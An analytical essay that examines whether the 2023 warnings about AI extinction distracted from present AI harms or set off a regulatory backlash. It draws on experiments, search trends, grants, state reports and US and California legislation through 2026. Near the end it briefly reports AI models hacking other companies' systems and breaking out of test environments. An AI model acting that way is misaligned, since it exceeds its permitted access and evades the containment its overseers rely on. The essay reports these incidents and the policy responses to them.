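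Nature's editors argued in a June editorial that talk of AI doomsday encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating it, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation, according to the extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

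Whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms is a separate question from whether they were correct, since a well-founded warning could take a great deal of attention from work on bias and a far-fetched one might take none. Some industry executives joined the industry's critics in calling the warnings a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, both complained that speculation about the future was crowding out current problems. If companies spread talk of extinction to escape regulation, Clegg and Gomez were undermining that effort.

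### How a distraction would work

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by four AI researchers, gives the fullest account of how the warnings could draw attention away from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and resources, and they take cues from each other about what to notice, so a whole society can focus on one subject. This resembles Baumgartner and Jones's account of Congress. Senators who spend an afternoon on rogue AI have less time for present harms such as software that rejects tenants.

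A shift in attention could lead to a shift in funding and staffing. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI might move money from groups that investigate police use of facial recognition to groups that study loss of control over AI, and a government could reassign its staff in the same way.

Lawmakers might also write rules for hypothetical systems and leave existing products alone, even if they still worry about bias. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* points out that Sam Altman signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that EU regulation might force OpenAI out of Europe. The EU rules concerned copyright, privacy and policing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, warned that rules against future rogue systems would strengthen the firms whose leaders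 had signed it.

Attention to AI is not fixed, so extinction warnings did not necessarily draw attention away from present harms. Time spent on extinction could replace time spent on unrelated subjects, such as farm policy, or a frightening story could lead people to ask what else AI does. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that people could worry about extinction and still talk about present harms. Both sides mostly asserted their views, although these can be tested.

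### Extinction headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich conducted three online experiments with 10,800 people in all:

- 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May
- 4,800 Americans on 13 June

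Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same across topics, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

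Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They came to think that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was in the next ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

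The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted the p-values because testing that many at once will produce some apparent effects by luck.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
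| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm. Six of the seven results for immediate harm are also positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, from the second study, is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur. A calculation from the published p-value shows that the third study's result is compatible with anything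 from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the second study's.

Participants stayed more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the third study, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms more likely, but they expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened.

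The experiments are large and well designed, but they measure reactions to five headlines, while people in 2023 heard the warnings for months. By 2024 many participants must have met the argument already, which would shrink any effect of hearing it again. A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, whereas distraction means attending to one danger at the expense of another. Participants did rank the risks in the first two studies, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than her paper's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

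The distraction claim therefore looks wrong about public concern. But the critics were at least as worried about institutions, and a committee has a limited number of hearing days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, describes the claim as still contested because the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Polls in 2023 also gave little sign that broad public alarm pushed Congress to act, so steady public concern about bias would not have guaranteed bias a place on Congress's calendar.

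### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence outside the laboratory. He said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on present harms. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism, and considered none of them conclusive on its own.

For the searches, he used data from January 2022 onwards and assumed a simple chain of causes. General interest in AI affects interest in extinction, and both affect interest in a third topic, such as copyright or a particular campaign group. Anything else that influences these searches must do so independently. On those assumptions, when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation:

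- searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5)
- searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4)
- searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (0.02 to 0.24)

Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that the warnings may have drawn attention away from. By his figures, "AI ethics" is another possible case, though the effect is very small. Most of the other eleven estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

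The assumption of independence is hard to accept. When Altman testified in May, senators asked about musicians' rights as well as superhuman machines, and the news reports could have sent people to search for both. An event like that raises interest in both topics at once, which can hide any competition between them. Grunewald conceded that his model was inaccurate and called the result weak evidence.

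His counts of Twitter followers do not depend on such a model. Researchers and campaigners known for work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the spring's warnings as before. Whittaker, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or just after. All three were prominent critics of the warnings, so some of the new followers may have followed them for the argument about extinction, and the figures do not show whether those people stayed for the work on bias.

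The grants are more informative, because groups that lose funding have to cut their work. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

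Foundations take months to approve a grant, so these figures can rule out only a quick loss of funding. They also omit funding for work on catastrophic risk. Grunewald's table lists eleven grants to three organisations since 2019, worth $6.8 million, while Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022 and to RAND in April 2023 came to $10.7 million. Work on catastrophic risk had richer backers, but it had them before the warnings were widely reported, and the money came from a different donor. There is no sign that groups working on present harms lost funding in 2023, and those in the table gained it.

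Grunewald concluded that the dispute was unimportant. He argued that if people could agree on how likely and how serious each danger was, they would have little left to say about distraction.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim as a formal argument. One premise holds that talk of existential risk has four effects:

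- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets companies steer public debate towards future risks
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether they are true.

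Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claims that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. Repeatedly telling politicians that its product might kill everyone would be a strange and risky way for a company to avoid regulation. As evidence that politicians have not been distracted, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

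They judge the claim "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms might want the law to make companies remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort.

Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper also relies on Grunewald for evidence on search trends and funding, so the two analyses are not independent. Its reconstruction leaves out the most plausible premise, that legislators have limited time. The Noema essay was based on that premise, but the paper does not include it among the four effects and deals with it only in passing, by noting that attention is not always zero-sum. The California example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the legislature had passed the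 bill that the governor vetoed, so legislators had spent time on catastrophic risk. They had also passed the deepfake bills, which is better evidence against distraction than the veto.

### What legislators wrote and said

The official record suggests that extinction did not displace other subjects. Most of the prominent AI bills in Congress in 2023 dealt with present harms, and the executive order devoted more space to them than to catastrophe. Extinction figured heavily in only one of the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held, while journalism and election deepfakes each had their own hearing.

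State governments left a fuller record. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The paper lists every risk the reports mentioned, however briefly, and sorts them using a catalogue based on 65 research documents about AI risk, so that the committees' concerns can be compared with those of researchers.

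| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 16% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

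No state report mentioned the main danger described in the pause letter. Comparing them with the research documents is a little unfair, since those were written to catalogue risks and the state reports had other purposes too. Vermont's report also dates from 2020, before the warnings. But state committees were plainly concerned with bias and misinformation, and state legislatures passed far more AI laws than Congress did.

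The reports did neglect some present harms. Only three of the 18 mentioned environmental damage and only three mentioned the concentration of power, both major concerns of the industry's critics. Talk of rogue AI cannot have pushed these subjects out, because the reports never mentioned it. A likelier explanation, from Migineishvili and colleagues, is that the committees covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks in every sector where the researchers compared the two, and heard heavily from industry. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies.

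National parliaments also kept talking about at least one present concern. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model, checked against human readers, to pick out the speeches that connected the technology to work. The share of all speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Within those, the share about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from 0.19% to 0.57%.

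The rise in speeches about AI and jobs does not fit well with a lasting distraction, but the data start in January 2023, so they contain almost nothing from before the warnings. Chueri and Törnberg also did not count speeches about extinction. Parliaments could have neglected jobs as a topic in 2023 and caught up later. Many of the speeches were optimistic, so the rise does not necessarily reflect growing concern about job losses. Of the responses members proposed, 55% were to invest in AI or encourage its use, 22% were to regulate or restrict it, and 2% were to compensate people who lost out.

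Taken by subject, legislative texts give the distraction claim very little support. Present harms filled most of them, and the warnings appear in few.

### Summits

The claim that the warnings drew attention away from present harms is stronger for international meetings, because the organisers of the Bletchley summit deliberately gave extreme dangers most of the sessions on risk. Even Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, though he thought it weaker than the evidence from the executive order, because an international meeting naturally favours global dangers. He noted that a summit on the environment is more likely to discuss climate change than litter, even if those attending care about both. Swoboda and colleagues make the same defence. It is a good reason to discuss extinction at a summit but a weaker reason to give bias so little time, since the same few companies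 sell the same models in dozens of countries.

A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still thought that catastrophe was possible. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the change because time and money were limited. The warnings do seem to have displaced present harms at Bletchley, but their effect on the summits lasted little more than a year.

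### The critics' best remaining case

The critics have a stronger argument about legal force, which a count of subjects misses because it treats a request for a report and a legal duty as equal. Biden's order imposed one new duty on AI developers, and it applied only to models more powerful than those then on sale. On hiring, housing and policing, the order mostly asked officials for guidance and studies. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an August 2023 article by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, had listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of tools already on the market. The order created little new risk for companies selling such tools.

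This pattern fits the idea that the rules were written for hypothetical systems, but it has another explanation. Biden could bind private firms only through existing laws. He could stretch a defence statute to cover reports on powerful models, but he had nothing as convenient for tenant screening. He did set firm rules for the government's own use of AI. Campaigners against present harms also had access to him. Buolamwini joined a closed-door meeting with Biden in June 2023 and raised the use of facial recognition in policing, education and health care, according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*.

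The warnings' effect on Congress is harder to determine. The privacy bill with civil rights checks on algorithms lost momentum in 2023, but Lenhart blamed the novelty of ChatGPT for that. Bills on algorithmic bias had also failed in earlier years, when hardly anyone in Congress talked about extinction, so such bills probably would not have passed in 2023 even without the warnings.

The critics' argument may hold up best if it covers all speculation about AI's future, not only extinction warnings. Leach also concluded that speculative claims about the future had obscured existing harms in the Senate hearings, but the claims she identified were mostly promises: that AI would cure diseases, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to lead. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues similarly that the prospect of artificial general intelligence is "tilting the scales" in debates about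 AI's effects on society. Extinction warnings and those promises both assume that far more powerful systems are coming soon. People who believe this may come to see a biased hiring tool as a temporary fault in an early product.

The state reports give this some support, since they emphasized benefits and didn't mention rogue AI. If it is right, much of the blame for any distraction would shift from the people warning about AI to the people selling it, although Altman and several others were doing both in 2023. Showing that the warnings drew Congress's attention away from present harms would take more specific evidence, such as a committee dropping a planned hearing on tenant screening to make room for one on rogue AI.

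## Did the coverage provoke a backlash?

The critics who called the warnings a distraction mostly wanted tougher rules for AI already in use. Another group wanted fewer rules and blamed frightening coverage for the demand for more. Some in this group mocked the warnings, some accused companies of signing them to shut out rivals, and some argued more generally against what they called "technopanic". A company can sign a true warning for a selfish reason, so the complaint about motives is separate from the others.

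### Ridicule

Extinction warnings drew laughter at the White House briefing of 30 March 2023, and Washington think tanks also dismissed them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which works mainly on defence and foreign policy, published two such commentaries. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to earlier alarms, such as a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, which followed Biden's executive order, compares such fears to the seventeenth-century fear of witches, which many elites and experts also shared.

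The witchcraft comparison is a fair answer to anyone who relied on the number of signatories. The failed forecasts are weaker evidence. They show that people often predict disasters that do not come, but farmers and governments helped prevent the predicted famines by greatly increasing crop yields.

### Suspicion of the companies

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, linked the warnings to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Borrowing an old comparison from Prohibition, he likened sincere believers in AI catastrophe to Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol, and company heads who wanted protection from competitors to bootleggers who profited from the ban. That October Andrew Ng, who later attended Schumer's doomsday forum, told an Australian newspaper that large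 technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

Altman's request for licences gave the suspicion some basis, because licensing paperwork is harder for a small firm to afford than for a large one. Even supporters of regulation saw the problem. The economist Anton Korinek, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the September 2023 webinar transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and warned there that rules could entrench existing companies.

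Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, repeat the common charge that fear was also good marketing for the companies. One of their examples is a New York Times profile of Anthropic that described employees' fears of catastrophe and appeared the day the company launched a new chatbot. The timing shows that Anthropic gained publicity from the fear, but it doesn't show that its employees were pretending.

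Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, gave a different explanation at the webinar. He said the companies faced a "classic collective action problem". Each would like to be more careful, but any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less scrupulous rivals, so they all wanted somebody to set rules for everyone. His example was Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they wanted more emphasis on safety and then ended up racing too.

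Both explanations predict that companies will ask for regulation, so the requests of 2023 are not evidence for one over the other. The companies' behaviour when a binding rule came close is more useful evidence. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's bill on the most powerful models, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Neither action fits a company seeking licences to keep out competitors or one that badly wanted a referee. OpenAI seems to have liked the general idea of regulation more than any particular bill.

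Some of the companies that dismissed the warnings had commercial reasons too. IBM, which promoted open-source models, told lawmakers that AI was not an existential risk. Roll Call reported that IBM spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023, on AI and other subjects.

### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote about technopanics a decade before ChatGPT, using the word for intense public, political and academic reactions to new media or technologies. The argument therefore already existed when the AI warnings came. After the pause letter asked developers to stop, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) urged lawmakers on 1 May 2023, four weeks before the extinction statement, to "hit pause" on any legislation aimed at generative AI until the panic had run its course (ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI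 Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023)).

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, lists existential risk, sustainability, technology ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas hostile to progress. It argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen also objected to work on present harms, so coverage of extinction warnings can explain only part of his opposition.

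Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make the fullest case. They accept that AI poses real dangers and that many critics discuss them calmly. But they argue that frightening stories attract readers, outlets compete to publish more of them, politicians feel pressure to respond, and the resulting rules address the most dramatic danger at the expense of useful technology.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he disagreed with almost every line. This is reasonably good evidence that news reports exaggerated when they presented the signatories as united by a fear of extinction.

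There is much less evidence about politicians. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count nearly 600 AI bills in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024, but do not show how many related to extinction. Their examples of government action include Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT over privacy and a letter from Hawley and Blumenthal to Meta about spam, fraud and harassment. They also misreport a question from Senator John Kennedy. He asked about reckless people using AI to kill everyone, but they write that he wanted deliberations to assume that AI itself wants to kill everyone.

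Weiss-Blatt and colleagues warn that fear leads to bad laws, citing the internment of Japanese Americans, though that comparison also appeals to fear. They note Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that humanity would die out by the end of the century without a world government, and they credit voluntary and mostly peaceful management with keeping nuclear weapons in check. But that management included binding treaties and international inspectors, so the history supports limited regulation at least as well as it supports none.

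### Thierer against Hendrycks

Thierer and Hendrycks debated the question at the Brookings webinar on 14 September 2023. Thierer said that AI policy was threatening to become "an all-out war on computation". He listed licensing, controls on chips, possible bans on open-source models, Ian Hogarth's idea of confining the most powerful systems to a single secure "island", and the suggestion in Time of bombing data centres. He argued that enforcing such measures worldwide would require a dangerous degree of government control. He considered that control a real existential risk, which people were proposing to accept to avoid a hypothetical one.

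Thierer also doubted that the controls could work. China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, and the United States had 118. The United Arab Emirates had just released an open model with 180 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 70 billion for Meta's. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then violated it. He preferred to regulate what AI does, rather than how people design it, through existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices.

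Hendrycks, who had about two minutes to reply, thought the supercomputer figures mainly counted machines built on ordinary processors. He said American companies dominated the market for the specialised chips used to train AI, which gave Washington a practical means of control. He also said rival governments had reason to fear engineered pandemics and runaway military systems too, so it made sense to seek an agreement before assuming that everyone would cheat.

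The reply makes a good point about chips and the feasibility of controls, but it does not address Thierer's more serious objection that successful worldwide controls could themselves be oppressive. However, Thierer chose some of the most extreme ideas in circulation, and no legislature was close to adopting proposals for an island or an air strike.

The two sides differed less in practice than their language suggests. Thierer accepted transparency rules, some registration and safety standards that went beyond voluntary good practice. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar who supported stronger oversight, wanted to begin with registration because nobody yet knew which standards to impose. Ted Lieu, another signatory of the extinction statement, told the same audience that Congress should allow time to see which predicted harms occurred, and that perhaps none would.

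### Looking for a reversal in Congress

Stronger signs of a legislative backlash, as distinct from hostile essays, would be sponsors withdrawing bills, committees replacing hearings about danger with hearings about innovation, or lawmakers abandoning positions they had taken. There would also have to be some reason to think the extinction coverage was responsible.

The main federal bills of 2023 lapsed when the Congress ended, as most bills do, and their sponsors did not disown them. Hawley and Blumenthal went further in 2025, introducing a bill to require federal testing of advanced models.

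There is more evidence of a change in emphasis than of a backlash. Schumer's group put "innovation" in the title of its May 2024 roadmap, and Roll Call found just one reference to existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material. Roll Call attributed this partly to the view of some in the industry that the fears were overblown. In December 2024 a House task force reported limited evidence for restricting open models and said Congress should not burden developers without a "clear, demonstrable risk".

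In *2024*, Techdirt's review of that year, Weiss-Blatt presents the House report as part of a "vibe shift" in Washington and argues that the panic of 2023 had begun to backfire. But innovation had been a leading theme of congressional debate before 2020, so its prominence in 2024 was partly a return to normal. And Lieu, one of the task force's co-chairs, was still worried about existential risk.

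Weiss-Blatt's European examples have a similar weakness. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, said he regretted that its reach was too broad and its requirements perhaps too demanding. That is a real change of mind, but the Commission published the original draft two years before the pause letter, and his regret is about the Act as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with extinction.

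### California's SB 1047

The strongest evidence of a backlash comes from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, build in safeguards and hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state board would have overseen the developers.

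OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and many start-ups opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. They mostly argued that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, discourage open-source releases, and create state rules for an issue that Congress should handle. Companies often raise such objections to costly rules, and they would probably have done so here whatever the press had written in 2023.

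Some opponents did cite the extinction debate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk that a few think tanks had promoted. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, used the distraction claim against the bill. She complained in a letter to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

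Opponents also had reason to distrust the bill's supporters. Weiss-Blatt points out that the Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. SB 1047 contained no such ban, but developers could reasonably wonder whether the bill's threshold would stay the same.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public false confidence. He did not reject the warnings, and said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws,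 according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The campaign against SB 1047 weakened and delayed regulation of catastrophic risk in California but did not stop it.

### The deregulatory turn of 2025

Donald Trump's return to office changed federal policy far more than any essay on technopanic had. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That complaint fits the order's sections on discrimination much better than its reporting rule for powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day, along with dozens of Biden's other orders on unrelated subjects.

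Vice President JD Vance came closer to the technopanic argument at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That May, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing with Altman titled "Winning the AI Race". The focus had shifted to innovation, but a different party now ran the committee, and its chairman, Ted Cruz, had long opposed new technology regulation.

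Republican support for deregulation had limits. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Senators were mainly concerned about states' powers, children's safety and performers' rights. The Republican turn toward deregulation therefore looks mostly like ordinary partisan change.

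Weiss-Blatt wrote in Freethink that the warnings' supporters had switched from talking about extinction and superintelligence to talking about "national security". This is partly true, but the extinction statement had already compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and senators had described the danger in security terms since 2023.

### Fear returns in 2026

Opponents were still making the technopanic argument in February 2026, when City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) complained that predictions of disaster were holding up important technology. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The account from Rep. Dave Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), does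 not mention any laughter. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

Members were reacting to Anthropic's recent decision to restrict access to its Mythos model because of its ability to break into computer systems, and many of those present openly worried about it. A few months later an OpenAI model carried out a hack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links that hack to the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Stuart Russell had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for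 a compulsory kill switch almost exactly three years earlier.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that statement. The bill is modest and would mainly have the government's AI testing centre track how far AI systems are developing their successors. None of the best-known bills of 2023 had such a clear link to an open letter.

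Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had led the House task force whose report Weiss-Blatt welcomed. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed that provision and required independent audits and incident reports from large developers. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill defines that term as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

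This sequence is consistent with attention that faded and then returned. Congress was less interested in the risk of catastrophe in 2024 and 2025, when the warnings were no longer new and no event had yet illustrated them. It became interested again when models began doing some of what the warnings had described. A backlash strong enough to discredit the subject would probably have made Republicans such as Crane, Moran and Obernolte reluctant to raise it.

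### The president and the "hoax"

Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 were the plainest attack on the extinction warnings by a leading politician. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him mocking the idea of robots "marching into our Cities" and comparing it with warnings about climate change. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, which implied a suspicion of regulatory capture.

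He was answering warnings from that month, not from 2023. The day before, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had written of a week of "news and warnings" about AI. Schiff said he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, and he welcomed the companies' request for regulation.

Trump's position then softened. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders his government opposed any form of "robust regulation". His administration did more than these statements suggested. By early December the new force had given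 developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill requiring approval before a model's release as making the administration's current approach official.

### The three bills before Congress

Three federal proposals on the most advanced models were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft would have.

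| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before any release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

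The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the pause letter asked for. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, limit the growth of a company's models and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues, who strongly favour the bill, think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

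*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs said companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, spoke of clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

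Maloy is also the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, since Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
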